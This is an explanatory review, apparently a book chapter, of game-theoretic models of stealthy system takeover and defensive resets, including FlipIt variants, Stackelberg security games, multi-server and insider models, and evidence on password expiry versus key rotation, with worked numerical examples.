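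Bowers and colleagues conclude that companies should change passwords at random intervals, but by their figures this achieves little when passwords are cheap to steal. At $4 per attack, the best random schedule has fewer resets than the 90-day policy, and the owner has sole control of the account only about 6% of the time. At $20 the attacker gives up, but resets then cost $1.70 a day to protect an account worth $2. Between $18 and $20, the recommended gap between resets falls from 66 days to 10 because the costs cross the 0.854 threshold, so a small error in the black-market price would greatly change the policy. These results also assume that a new password locks the thief out, which is doubtful when people choose predictable ones.

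The second case looks much better for the defender. A company has 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents. Replacing a key costs $1. A stolen key costs the company $200 a year in leaked documents but earns the thief only $4. One attack costs $10,000 and, in the worst case, yields all 10,000 keys without anyone noticing. Stealing every key would thus earn the attacker $40,000 a year, and

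k1 = $10,000 ÷ $40,000 per year = 0.25 years, or three months.

If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than every three months, even a last-move attacker can't make a profit. This costs about $4 per key per year and protects $200. Against an attacker who can't observe the dates, replacing the keys every six months is enough and costs $2 per key per year.

Bowers and colleagues then suppose that a cloud provider manages the keys and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of detecting the theft of any one of them. If detection makes the stolen keys worthless, a thief who takes all 10,000 has a 63% chance of getting nothing. Attacks then cost 2.7 times as much relative to what they earn, and the company can wait 248 days between replacements, which cost $1.47 per key per year.

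These favourable results assume that the thief earns a fiftieth of what the company loses. If a key were worth $40 a year to the thief, the company would have to replace it every nine days, which would cost $40 a year. If it were worth $200, as it is to the company, replacing it about every two days would cost as much as the documents are worth. A value of $4 a year is plausible for a criminal who has to find a buyer, but it may not hold for a competitor who wants one particular design, or a government that wants an AI company's models.

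### Conditions for driving the attacker out

The case for driving attackers out assumes that they respond to costs, and some may not. If an attacker in the running example ignores its losses and keeps attacking every 100 days, a defender who announced a 19.9-day interval has a benefit of 0.8, which is no worse than in the equilibrium. If it attacks every 20 days instead, the benefit falls to 0.4. A last-move attacker that accepts losses does more harm, because it can strike after every reset of a 9.9-day schedule and leave the defender with no control and a benefit of −0.2.

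An attacker can also respond to different costs than the defender has in mind, because its decision depends on the cost of one more attack. A government team on fixed salaries costs much the same whether it attacks or not, and once it has developed its tools and studied the network, another attempt may cost far less than the first.

The defender also has to know k1. Van Dijk and colleagues assume that both players know the move costs from the start. *BG-FlipIn* relaxes the assumption of complete knowledge by turning the fixed-interval game into a Bayesian game, in which players assign probabilities to what they don't know about each other.

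A defender unsure of the attack cost can choose a reset interval by weighing the two possible mistakes. In the earlier example, an attack costs either 5 or 10 days. If the attacker knows the reset rate but not the dates, an interval of just under 10 days yields 0.8 at either cost, while one of just under 20 days yields 0.9 if the attack costs 10 days and 0.25 if it costs 5. The longer interval is better on average only if the defender thinks the chance of the 5-day cost is below about 15%.

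### Discounting

In the discounted game of Merlevede and colleagues, control is worth less the later it comes. The attacker bears the cost of an attack immediately but gains from it gradually, so discounting makes every attack less attractive. If the cost of an attack, k1, is greater than the total discounted value of controlling the system forever, the attacker won't attack even if the defender never resets. This deterrence therefore doesn't depend on what the attacker knows about the reset schedule.

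However, a 10-day attack cost would keep the attacker in the running example away from an undefended system only if control lost value extremely fast, by nearly 10% every day. A press release due out tomorrow might lose value at that rate, but a company's source code would not. Merlevede and colleagues also caution that the protection weakens if the target becomes more valuable to the attacker.

Discounting also makes the defender reset less often, and it can create up to three equilibria where the original game had one. Whenever there are several equilibria, the defender never resets in at least one of them. In one example with a very impatient defender, the defender's benefit is 0, 0.38 or 0.69, depending on which equilibrium the players reach. A defender who can commit to a reset rate can avoid the worst equilibrium.

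When a resource loses value steadily, equal gaps between resets also stop making sense. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing* (Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) studies schedules on which the resource produces the same amount of value between any two moves. If value falls by 1% a day and each gap covers a tenth of the total, the first tenth takes about 11 days and the ninth takes 69. The defender makes only a finite number of resets before the system is no longer worth protecting. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* finds that when discounting is slow enough for the resource's total value to remain infinite, the conditions for an equilibrium are the same as without discounting.

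### Making the commitment believable

Even if the defender knows the attacker's costs exactly, resets drive the attacker out only if the attacker believes they will continue. Merlevede and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists in which the defender resets and the attacker stays away. Weekly resets failed in the four-week game for the same reason. The defender can therefore drive the attacker out only if something stops it from changing its plan.

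In the running example, cancelling the resets would save the defender 10% of the system's value. An attacker who has stayed away can't see whether the resets have stopped, and can find out only by attacking, which takes effort worth 10 days of control. If the resets are still running every 19.9 days, the attacker gains almost that much control on average, for a net loss of about an hour's worth. If they have stopped, it keeps the system indefinitely. An attacker with any doubts therefore has good reason to try once in a while, so a defender who continues the resets as promised should still expect the occasional attack.

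Automating the resets makes a commitment to them more credible, because somebody has to decide to switch them off. A contract with customers or a regulator would do more, since breaking it carries a penalty. Either way, the defender has to prove the rate without revealing the dates. An outside auditor could confirm that a company rebuilds its servers at least every 19 days without disclosing when. If the dates leaked, the company would have to rebuild its servers about twice as often to keep the same attacker out.

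## Choosing which machines and credentials to reset

So far the defender has protected one system and only had to decide when to reset it. A real organisation has many machines and credentials and too few people to reset them all often, so it also has to decide which ones to reset. If it never resets one server, an attacker who notices will target that server.

### Stackelberg security games

A *Stackelberg security game* models a defender with too few guards to cover every target. The defender commits to a probability of covering each one. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff, without knowing where the guards will be that day. *Playing games for security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues) gave an algorithm for a version in which the defender doesn't know which type of attacker it faces.

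Suppose a team can carry out one reset a night. A server that stores credentials is worth 10 to the attacker and a research host is worth 5. An attack succeeds unless the team resets that target the same night, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the team resets the store with probability c and the host otherwise, the attacker expects

10 × (1 − c) from the store, and 5 × c from the host.

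When c is 2/3, the attacker expects the same 3.33 from either target. If the team always reset the store, it would lose 5 at the unprotected host. If it chose by tossing a fair coin, it would lose an average of 5 at the store. The team has to draw at random each night, because an attacker could learn a fixed schedule even if its frequencies were right. For example, if the team reset the store for two nights and the host on the third, the attacker could hit the store every third night and gain 10.

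Adding a test server worth 2 doesn't change the team's resets. The attacker expects 3.33 from attacking the store or the host, which is more than the test server is worth, so the team never resets it. If the team could manage two resets a night, it would reset the store, the host and the test server with probabilities of 0.875, 0.75 and 0.375. The attacker would then expect 1.25 from each.

Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, a review of the field, set out the general problem. Each player has one payoff if the attacked target t is covered and another if it is not. With coverage probability c(t), the defender's expected payoff is

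U(t) = c(t) × covered payoff + (1 − c(t)) × uncovered payoff,

and the attacker's, V(t), has the same form with the attacker's own payoffs. The defender chooses the coverage probabilities that maximise U(t\*), subject to two conditions:

- V(t\*) ≥ V(t) for every target t, so that t\* is the attacker's best choice;
- each c(t) lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to no more than the number of guards.

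One way to solve this is to take each target in turn as t\*, find the best coverage that makes the attacker choose it, and keep the best result. Each target requires solving one linear program, a type of problem computers solve quickly.

At the optimum, several targets are often equally good for the attacker. The usual solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker then picks the one that is best for the defender. Sinha and colleagues point out that the defender can usually make the attacker strictly prefer that target by shifting coverage slightly.

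In their example, two guards protect four targets with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and the attacker's expected payoff is exactly zero whichever target it attacks. The defender's expected loss is 0.5 if the attacker chooses the first target and about 4.7 if it chooses the fourth. A tiny shift in coverage steers the attacker to the first target only if the defender knows the attacker's payoffs precisely. If the fourth target is worth slightly more to the attacker than the defender believes, the attacker chooses it instead, and the expected loss is about nine times what the defender planned for.

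The guards may also be unable to cover some combinations of targets. The defender then has to choose among complete rosters instead of setting a probability for each target, and the number of rosters grows very fast. In a game for screening airport passengers, the defender had more than 10^33 strategies. One approach is to solve the game with a few rosters, then add others that improve the result.

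### Airports, patrols and wildlife parks

Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game in 2007 to randomise the checkpoints on its access roads. The US Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009 with a program that assigns marshals at random, and the US Coast Guard has used another to plan patrols in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. Rangers in Malaysia and Uganda have tested a version for anti-poaching patrols.

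Sinha and colleagues describe several of these systems as tested or evaluated, but give no figures for the attacks they prevented. Such figures would be hard to produce for airports, because attacks are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that the security works. Poaching and fare evasion happen often enough for researchers to compare patrol plans. Models of poaching assume that poachers choose targets at random, with a lower probability for well-guarded ones, because poachers don't calculate like the attacker in the basic game. Researchers then estimate from past behaviour how strongly patrols deter poachers.

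According to the review, most of the deployed systems did not account for uncertainty about the game's parameters, because doing so made the calculations too large.

### Why hidden takeovers need a different game

In a security game, the attack ends within the day and the defender knows whether it happened. But an intruder who takes over a server unnoticed keeps it until the next reset, so the value of an attack depends on how much time is left before that reset.

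Suppose the credential store and the research host are worth 10 and 5 per day, and the attacker notices each reset and attacks again the next morning. With the same probabilities as before, the team resets the store on two nights in three, so each attack on it gains 1.5 days of control on average, worth 15. The team resets the host on one night in three, so each attack on it gains three days on average, also worth 15. An attack was unprofitable in the one-night game if it cost more than 3.33, but here it is unprofitable only if it costs more than 15. If it costs less, the attacker takes both machines, since it is no longer limited to attacking one.

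The team could safely ignore the test server, worth 2 a day, before, but now the attacker takes it permanently. To make attacks on all three machines equally unattractive, the team has to reset them in proportion to their value, on 10, 5 and 2 nights out of 17, so that each attack gains the attacker 17.

*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* raises a similar objection to security games. An attacker who has observed the defender's past moves can act before the defender changes its policy, and a game with only two stages can't represent a persistent attacker. Sinha and colleagues list further difficulties with computer networks: the systems keep changing, nobody can list every possible attack, and attackers may trick users into helping them. They also describe how a defender can learn the best coverage against an attacker with unknown payoffs by trying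 different coverages and observing the response, but a defender who can't see takeovers can't observe that response.

### Sharing a limited number of resets

*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* models a defender who can make a limited number of resets a day across all its machines, and an attacker who can run a limited number of attacks at once. Each machine has its own value, reset cost, attack cost and attack time. The attacker sees every reset, so it either attacks a machine immediately after a reset or leaves it alone until the next reset.

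If attacks in the running example take 5 days, the attacker breaks even when the defender resets each machine every 15 days, which is the attack time plus k1. A team that can reset one machine a day could therefore keep the attacker out of nearly 15 such machines, and an organisation with 300 would need just over 20 resets a day.

When resets are limited, the attacker can rank machines by comparing the net gain from each attack with the working time it takes. The defender can rank them by comparing the burden of each reset with the time in control it regains, which is how long the attacker needs to break in again. If the attacker always starts again at once, a reset that is as bad for the defender as losing 2 days of control is worthwhile only if the next break-in takes longer than 2 days.

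Resetting a machine that fails this test can still be worthwhile if the resets are frequent enough to drive the attacker out. The paper overlooks this when it concludes that a defender who commits to a schedule should never protect such a machine. If attacks take one day and the other costs match the running example, resetting every 11 days, or slightly more often, keeps the attacker away. This costs about 18% of the machine's value, whereas leaving the machine alone loses all of it.

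When attack times are fixed, the game always has at least one equilibrium, and it may have several, some better for the defender than others. In one example with two equally valuable machines, the defender can divide its resets equally between them, or use them all on the first machine and let the attacker keep the second. Both plans are part of an equilibrium, but the defender loses less by dividing its resets. More capacity can even lower the attacker's payoff. This happens in one type of equilibrium, where the defender has unused resets and responds to a stronger attacker by using more of them.

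The paper's example has five machines, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a committed defender with about a quarter of the resets needed to drive the attacker out of all of them. If the attacker has little capacity, the defender does best to spread its resets across every machine. As the attacker's capacity grows, the defender does better to give up the least valuable machines and reset the others more often.

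The paper's algorithm builds a nearly optimal plan one machine at a time. With fixed budgets, the running time grows with the fifth power of the number of machines, so ten times as many machines take 100,000 times as long. The model also treats the machines as independent, so holding one doesn't help the attacker retake another.

### When several machines protect one secret

*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends FlipIt to systems with several resources, such as machines or credentials. Under its "all" rule, the attacker controls the system only while it holds every resource, such as all the pieces of a split key. Under its "any" rule, one resource is enough, as when any one of several administrators' passwords opens the same database.

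The two rules require opposite schedules. Suppose the defender resets each of five servers every 20 days, and the attacker takes over all five at a random moment.

| | Reset all five together | Reset one every 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs all five | 10 days of control | 2 days of control |
| Attacker needs any one | 10 days of control | 18 days of control |

If the attacker needs all five servers, resetting any one ends its control, so the defender should stagger the resets. If one server is enough, the attacker keeps its access until the defender has reset all five, so the defender should reset them together. Laszka and colleagues recommend the same for cryptographic keys. When one key is enough for the attacker and some keys cost much more to replace than others, they recommend replacing the costlier keys less often while keeping the schedules aligned.

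An attacker who needs every server usually does best to attack them all at once. If attacks and resets on each of five servers come at random times and equally often, the attacker holds all five about 17% of the time by attacking them simultaneously, compared with about 3% by attacking each one independently.

Some servers that protect the same secret may also be harder to attack than others. *Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2017) solves the "all" rule for servers with different costs, assuming that both players move at random times and treat each server independently. Suppose resetting either of two servers costs the defender the equivalent of 2 days of control, while an attack costs the attacker half a day on the weaker server and 2 days on the stronger one. In equilibrium, the defender resets the weaker server every 25 days on average and the stronger one every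 10. The defender resets the stronger server more often because the attacker needs both, and the stronger one costs more to retake.

### How splitting a secret raises the cost of an attack

In the running example, splitting a key across five servers under the "all" rule means an attacker must hold it for 50 days, instead of 10, to make up for the effort of taking it. If the defender staggers the resets, an attacker who strikes all five servers at a random moment breaks even when the defender resets one of them every 100 days, compared with every 20 days for a single server. Each of the five servers then needs a reset only every 500 days.

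Most of this saving depends on the attacker not knowing which server the defender has reset. An attacker who knows can retake just that server, at a cost of 10 days, instead of retaking all of them at a cost of 50. To keep such an attacker out, the defender has to reset a server at least every 10 days, as often as it would with a single server. Splitting the key still makes the first break-in cost five times as much. Each reset also has to renew the pieces of the key, as in proactive cryptography.

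Splitting can help even when attacks are cheap. In the model of Leslie and colleagues, let r be the cost of attacking one server divided by the cost of resetting it. With n identical servers, the attacker's benefit in equilibrium is

(1/(1 + r))^n × (1 − n × r/(1 + r)),

which is positive only if n is less than 1 + 1/r. In the running example r is 5, so two servers are enough to make attacks unprofitable. If the costs are the other way round, with resets costing 10 days and attacks 2, then r is 0.2 and the attacker breaks even at six servers.

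| Servers | Attacker's control | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.33 | 0 |

These figures overstate how well the defender does, because they are based on an attacker that treats each server independently. An attacker that struck all six at once, at the best rate against the same resets, would still have a benefit of about 0.13.

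When there are enough servers to make every attack unprofitable, the defender again has the problem of making a commitment believable. Leslie and colleagues also simulated players who knew only their own costs and responded to how often the other had moved in the past. The players settled into the predicted equilibrium if both were active on every server in it, but their behaviour was unstable if no such equilibrium existed. A real defender would have trouble playing this way because it can't count hidden attacks.

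### When the attacker needs only some of the machines

In many systems, an attacker has to compromise more than one machine but not all of them. Some websites can keep running until two thirds of their servers are down, and some protocols for reaching agreement between computers fail once an attacker controls more than a third of the computers. *Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2015) studies an attacker who needs to control at least t of n servers.

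In their simplest case, the attacker takes servers one at a time at random moments, and the defender resets the whole system at random moments. If the attacker makes a takeovers per day and the defender makes b full resets per day, the next event is a takeover with probability a/(a + b). To gain control, the attacker needs t takeovers in a row without a reset, so its share of control is

(a/(a + b))^t.

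If the attacker compromises each server every 10 days on average and the defender resets each one equally often, an attacker who needs one server has control half the time. An attacker who needs three servers at once has control 12.5% of the time, and one who needs five has control about 3% of the time.

Leslie and colleagues find that with full resets the equilibrium depends only on the threshold and the players' costs, not on the total number of servers, n. Adding servers therefore gives no extra protection unless the attacker also has to take over more of them. They also find that the threshold a defender needs falls as the attacker's costs rise.

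The model leaves out a drawback of high thresholds for the owner. If it takes five pieces to reconstruct a key, legitimate users need five pieces too, and a few broken servers could lock them out.

### Moving through a network

In all these games the attacker can reach any machine directly, but a real intruder often has to go through one machine to reach another. In *FlipDyn in Graphs*, Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan (2024) represent a network as nodes joined by links. At each of a fixed number of steps, the attacker and the defender each either spend resources to move the contest to a neighbouring node or stay idle. If only one of them acts, that player's choice takes effect. If they choose different neighbours, the contest stays where it is.

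The method works backwards from the last step. For each node, it builds a table of the costs that would follow from every pair of moves, then uses a linear program to find the equilibrium of that small game. The results give the cost of being at each node one step earlier.

The paper also has exact formulas for nodes that form a line. Suppose the attacker is at the start of the line, and the defender would lose the equivalent of 40 days of control over the remaining steps if the attacker moved one node forward. With the running example's costs, the defender should act with probability 1 − 10/40, or 75%, and the attacker should try to advance with probability 2/40, or 5%. As in FlipIt, the attacker's cost determines how often the defender acts.

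Banik and colleagues give both players a signal that shows who is in control, so the defender always knows where the attacker is. This makes the game much easier to solve, but it removes the reason for resetting machines without evidence of an intrusion. They also describe an earlier game, Cut-the-Rope, in which the defender tries to cut an intruder's backdoor access somewhere along the intruder's route. Its designers tested it on published maps of possible attacks on robots.

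Stackelberg security games, which don't model hidden control, have reached the scale of national airport screening, but the worked examples of games with hidden takeovers are much smaller. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* considers at most five machines. Laszka and colleagues computed the attacker's best timing against two resources over 30 time steps. This required 900 variables, and the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of resources. When they searched for an equilibrium by letting each side respond to the other in turn, the strategies usually cycled.

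## Resets that leave the intruder an advantage

In FlipIt, a reset erases the attacker's progress, so the next takeover takes as much effort as the first. An intruder who has spent months inside a network usually keeps some advantage after a reset. They remember how the system works, and they may still have a helper on the staff or access somewhere the reset didn't reach.

The most familiar advantage is access that survives the reset. A rebuilt server may share a network with another machine that the intruder controls. Malicious code in firmware, the software stored on a machine's own chips, runs before the operating system starts and usually survives a disk wipe. The intruder may also have created a second credential, such as an access key, that nobody cancels when employees change their passwords. Suppose one of these lowers the cost of the next takeover in the running example from 10 days'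 worth of control to 1. To drive out an attacker who doesn't know the reset dates, the defender would have to reset more than once every 2 days, rather than once every 20. Each reset costs the defender 2 days' worth of control, so resetting that often would cost more than the system is worth.

Even when every machine is clean, an intruder who has mapped the network and knows which programs have exploitable flaws can break in again faster than a newcomer. To remove this advantage, the defender has to change the things the intruder knows about.

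A cooperating insider outlasts any reset, because the organisation itself gives the insider a new password afterwards.

### Erasing what the attacker has learned

PLADD (Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender), a 2015 game by Jones and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, models an attacker who retains knowledge after a reset. Each attack takes a random time to succeed, but after the attacker's first success, later attacks tend to succeed sooner.

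One of the defender's resets, a *take*, regains control but leaves the attacker's knowledge and any attack in progress untouched. The other, a *morph*, uses more resources but also cancels the attack and returns the attacker to its original, slower speed. In practice, a morph might change a system's network addresses or rearrange its programs in memory.

The attacker notices any reset that ends its control, and it notices every morph because its attack stops working. Starting an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount α, and continuing it lowers the payoff by β per unit of time. If an attack is never more likely to succeed later than sooner, and the resets come at equal intervals, the attacker does best to start again as soon as it loses control.

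Jones and colleagues ask what it costs the defender to drive this attacker out. Suppose attack times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ, and takes come every τ units of time. The attacker's average gain between two takes has three parts:

- It spends (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ of the interval attacking, and has control for the rest.
- It pays β for each unit of time it spends attacking.
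- It pays α for a new attack only if the last one succeeded, which has probability 1 − e^(−λτ).

Its gain is therefore zero when

τ = (α + (1 + β)/λ) × (1 − e^(−λτ)).

(The printed version has a plus sign in the last bracket, but the derivation gives a minus.) A morph cancels the current attack, so the attacker has to pay α again whether or not that attack had succeeded. The break-even interval for morphs is

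τ = α + (1 + β)/λ × (1 − e^(−λτ)),

where λ is now the slower rate of an attacker who knows nothing.

In both of the paper's examples with exponential attack times, a take costs 1, a morph costs 3, α is 1 and β is 0.2. An attacker who has learned the system needs 10 units of time on average to break in. In one example, a morph raises this average to 100 units, and the defender does best to use only morphs, about every 43 units, for a benefit of 0.93. In the other, a morph raises it only to 20 units, and the defender does best to use only takes, about every 5.5 units, for a benefit of 0.82.

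The table adds the alternatives, calculated from the same equations, and a case in between.

| Speed-up from learning | Takes only | Morphs only | Takes and morphs in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 3.2-fold | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Twofold | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The first column doesn't change, because a defender who never morphs always faces an attacker who has learned the system. The value of a morph depends on how much it slows the attacker down. If it slows the attacker tenfold, morphs alone cost the defender 0.07 per unit of time. Adding one take to each cycle stretches the cycle from 43 units to 53, but the 10 extra units cost 0.10 each, so the defender is better off without the take. If a morph slows the attacker only twofold, morphs alone cost 0.26 per unit and takes alone cost 0.18.

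This is why the best plan switches abruptly from no morphs to only morphs. Jones and colleagues searched many combinations of costs and speeds and reported none in which a mixture beat both pure plans. Their equations allow a narrow exception, shown in the middle row, but the gain is small. They found a more gradual change when attacks are much cheaper than resets. A mixture also does better in an example with uniformly distributed attack times, where its benefit is 0.73, compared with 0.70 for morphs alone.

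In the running example, suppose an attack takes an average of 50 days for a new attacker and 5 days for one who has learned the system, with no running cost. Ordinary resets then drive the attacker out if they happen about every 14 days, while resets that also erase the attacker's knowledge need to happen only about every 35 days. The more thorough reset is worth using if it costs less than 5 days of control, or two and a half times the cost of an ordinary reset.

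### How much a morph slows an attacker

A defender who overestimates the effect of a morph can do much worse than one who uses takes alone. In the Sandia example, suppose the defender expects a tenfold effect and morphs every 43 units. If the real effect is only twofold, the attacker has control 59% of the time, and the defender's benefit is 0.34 instead of the 0.82 from takes alone.

Jones and colleagues had no measurements of this effect, and they conclude that future models need real scenarios and data to be truly useful. They cite a 2004 study of address-space layout randomisation, a defence that places the parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory. The study found that rearranging the memory repeatedly, instead of once, at most doubles the attacker's effort. That limit applies to an attacker still searching for the layout, so it can't be substituted directly for PLADD's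 speed-up, but it suggests that a tenfold effect is not a safe assumption.

In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell found settings at which changing a system to defend it makes it less secure. Mitchell's 2016 slides of the same title describe a persistent attacker who can pause and resume attacks while the defender rotates the system through several configurations. Such an attacker can wait for a configuration it knows how to exploit. If each configuration independently has a 10% chance of being exploitable, a set of five has a 41% chance of containing at least one that is. Adding configurations therefore helps only if each one is replaced before the attacker can finish its attack.

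### Insiders who sell information

An insider can also tell the attacker when a reset has happened. In *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information* (2016), Feng, Zheng and colleagues study a defender who resets at exponentially distributed intervals and an attacker who learns of each reset after a random delay and can then retake the system at once. The insider can shorten this delay in return for payment, but also has a share in the organisation's success and may instead protect the system, which lengthens the delay.

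The defender announces an average reset rate, the insider chooses a side, and the attacker then decides whether to attack. Without an insider, the defender again drives the attacker out when the cost of a reset is low, tolerates attacks when it is higher, and never resets when it is very high.

Feng and colleagues then add an insider whom the defender doesn't know about. If the defender was resetting just often enough to drive the attacker out, a slightly faster warning from the insider makes attacks profitable again. They therefore recommend resetting a little more often than would be best without an insider.

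Their tests are numerical. In one, an insider who can change the attacker's speed of learning by up to 20% never helps the defender, while one who can change it by up to 80% helps over a wide range of reset costs. The model uses one number for both the insider's influence and their share of the organisation's profits, so the loyalty of powerful insiders is partly an assumption.

The payoff formula also contains a mistake that matters to a defender. It calculates the attacker's gain as the average gap between resets minus the average delay. In the running example with a 5-day delay, this implies that resets every 15 days on average are enough to drive the attacker out. But the attacker attacks only in gaps that outlast the delay, and those gaps are longer than average. With exponential resets, the expected time to the next reset is always 15 days, however long the attacker took to notice the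 last one. That exceeds the 10 days of control needed to justify an attack, so attacking is profitable and the attacker has control 75% of the time. The defender's benefit is about 0.12, whereas the formula gives 0.87.

The correct threshold is an average gap of 10 days between resets, regardless of the delay. A tip-off therefore can't bring back an attacker when random resets are frequent enough to drive them out, but it does increase the damage when resets are less frequent. With resets every 15 days on average, an attacker who hears of each one immediately has control all the time instead of 75% of the time.

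### Insiders who take part of the value

*BG-FlipIn* (2025) again uses fixed intervals and studies an insider who takes part of what the system produces while the defender has control. A malicious insider steals for personal gain, a corrupt one steals because the attacker pays them, and an inadvertent one leaks without realising it. The defender knows only how likely each type is.

If the insider takes a share γ, and attacks cost sufficiently more than resets, the defender still resets every 2·k1 days in equilibrium. The attacker moves more often, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), and the defender's benefit is

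1 − γ − k0/k1.

If a corrupt insider in the running example leaks 30%, the defender still resets every 20 days, but attacks come every 70 days instead of every 100, and the defender's benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

In this game, a malicious insider steals only while the defender has enough control to make stealing worthwhile, so making resets more burdensome can help the defender. If the insider must give up 0.8 of the value taken in order to steal it, increasing the defender's loss per reset from 2 days to 4.5 raises the defender's benefit from 0.5 to 0.55. The insider stops stealing because the defender has control less often, though few organisations would want to protect themselves by making their own defence more burdensome.

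The model also never adds the leaked share to the attacker's benefit, even when the attacker pays for it. An attacker would have no reason to buy a leak that gained it nothing. If the attacker received the 30%, resets could no longer drive it out completely, because it would profit from the insider even while the defender had control.

The paper tests its strategy in 100 simulations with randomly chosen insiders, and on three rented cloud machines that estimate the state of a simulated process. When the type of insider changed most erratically, the cloud test gave the defender a total benefit of 8.7 over 36 runs, compared with 5.3 for strategies that assume one known type at a time. However, the attacker's strategy changed along with the defender's. With the costs used, the defender resets every 2 units of time in both cases, but the attacker strikes only every 10 units against the paper's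 strategy, compared with as often as every 2.5 against the others. The defender scored better because it faced fewer attacks, so the experiment gives no evidence for a different reset schedule.

### Password expiry as a test

Forced password changes are the only kind of scheduled reset for which researchers have measured the advantage an intruder keeps, which is how much the old password reveals about the new one.

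For *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) obtained 51,141 password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. The hashes came from 10,374 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. They recovered 31,075 of the passwords and studied the 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password that the owner had later replaced.

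They then wrote a program that tries small changes to an old password, such as capitalising a letter, increasing a digit or repeating a final symbol. They trained it on some accounts to learn which changes to try first, then tested it on others. In *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*, Schneier quotes typical examples from the study, in which "tarheels#1" became "tArheels#1" after one forced change and "taRheels#1" after the next.

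Given one old password, the program found a later one in 41% of accounts, in under 3 seconds on average. This applies to an attacker who can test guesses privately, for example against a stolen encrypted file. A login page that locks after a few failures is harder to attack, but a simpler version of the program still succeeded within 5 guesses in 13% of accounts and within 10 guesses in 18%. The later password wasn't always the next one, so some successful guesses found a password set several forced changes after the old one.

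The sample is biased towards weak passwords, because Zhang and colleagues had to leave out accounts for which they recovered no usable password. Even if the program had failed on all of those, it would have succeeded on about 31% of all the accounts.

In the running example, random resets every 10 days on average are enough to drive out a last-move attacker. If the attacker can guess the new password with almost no effort after 41% of resets, a takeover lasts 17 days on average instead of 10. The defender would then have to reset about every 6 days, and its benefit would fall from 0.8 to 0.66.

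This calculation is too optimistic because it treats every password change as an independent draw, while people keep their habits. The program succeeded on up to 63% of accounts whose owners had already made a new password by altering an old one. If someone always adds 1 to the last digit, an intruder who has noticed the pattern can get back in however often the password changes.

Stronger passwords didn't solve the problem either. The program did best against the weakest fifth of accounts, succeeding in up to 54% of them. Its success rate fell to 22% in the next fifth but rose again to 40% or more in the three strongest fifths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard to invent a good password may be unwilling to do it again.

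Password expiry is also traditionally justified as a way to interrupt an attacker who is still guessing. Chiasson and van Oorschot, in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies* (2015), judged the advantage to be minor at best. The gain is limited even when passwords are perfectly random. Suppose an attacker could try every possible password in exactly one year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to succeed within the year. If it changes every three months, the attacker has a one-in-four chance each quarter and still succeeds within the year with probability 1 − (3/4)^4, or 68%. However often the password changes, that probability never falls below 63%.

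Official advice has also turned against periodic password changes. The 2017 edition of NIST's digital identity guidelines advised organisations not to require them, and the 2025 edition prohibits organisations that follow the guidelines from requiring them. Both editions require a change when there is evidence that the password is compromised.

### Why keys are different

The evidence on passwords undercuts the advice of Bowers and colleagues to change them at random times, because random timing doesn't make the new password harder to guess. If a thief can guess "tarheels#2" from "tarheels#1", the timing of the change makes little difference.

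The recommendation to rotate cryptographic keys still holds, because a computer can generate each key at random and independently of the last. A thief with an old 128-bit key would still need about 2^127 guesses on average to find its replacement. Such a reset removes the stolen key's value completely, as FlipIt assumes. The same is true of a password that a password manager generates at random, so the important distinction is whether a person or a machine chose the secret.

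Each new key must also be independent of the old one. If a system calculates it from the old key, a thief can do the same calculation and keep up with every rotation. The new key also has to reach its users by a route the intruder can't observe. If a company rotates its keys every week but distributes them from a server the intruder still controls, the intruder gets every new key.

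## Theft that a reset cannot undo

Replacing a stolen key locks out the thief, but it can't take back the messages the thief has already read. Similarly, once an intruder has copied a finished file, a reset can no longer protect its contents. FlipIt doesn't model these losses, because it rewards both players only for time in control.

In the equilibrium of the running example, the attacker attacks every 100 days and has control 10% of the time. If the resource is a live mailbox, the defender loses a tenth of its value. If it is a finished design, the attacker copies it in the first attack, which comes after 50 days on average and no later than day 100. The defender keeps paying for resets after that, but they no longer protect the design.

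Takeovers in FlipIt are instant, so resets can't deter a thief who needs only a moment's access to steal a file. The thief attacks if the file is worth more than the $10 million the attack costs, regardless of how often the defender resets. Resets can affect a one-time theft only if the theft takes time.

### What the thief keeps

| Asset | What a reset ends | What the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
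| Live access, such as a mailbox or the use of a server | All further use | Whatever it read or did before the reset |
| Documents that people keep changing | Access to later versions | Old copies, which go out of date |
| Signing key | New forgeries, once everyone rejects the old key | Forgeries that somebody has already accepted |
| Decryption key | Access to messages under the new key | Every message under the old key that it can get hold of |
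| Finished file | Nothing | The whole file |

FlipIt fits the first row well but does not fit the last row at all. The faster a document changes, the more it resembles live access rather than a finished file. Resetting a signing key works only if the recipients also stop trusting the old key.

One system often holds several of these assets. A mail server, for example, has both today's messages and a ten-year archive. An intruder might copy the archive in the first week and then gain more each day from new mail, so the model must include a one-time gain as well as a daily one.

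### FlipLeakage

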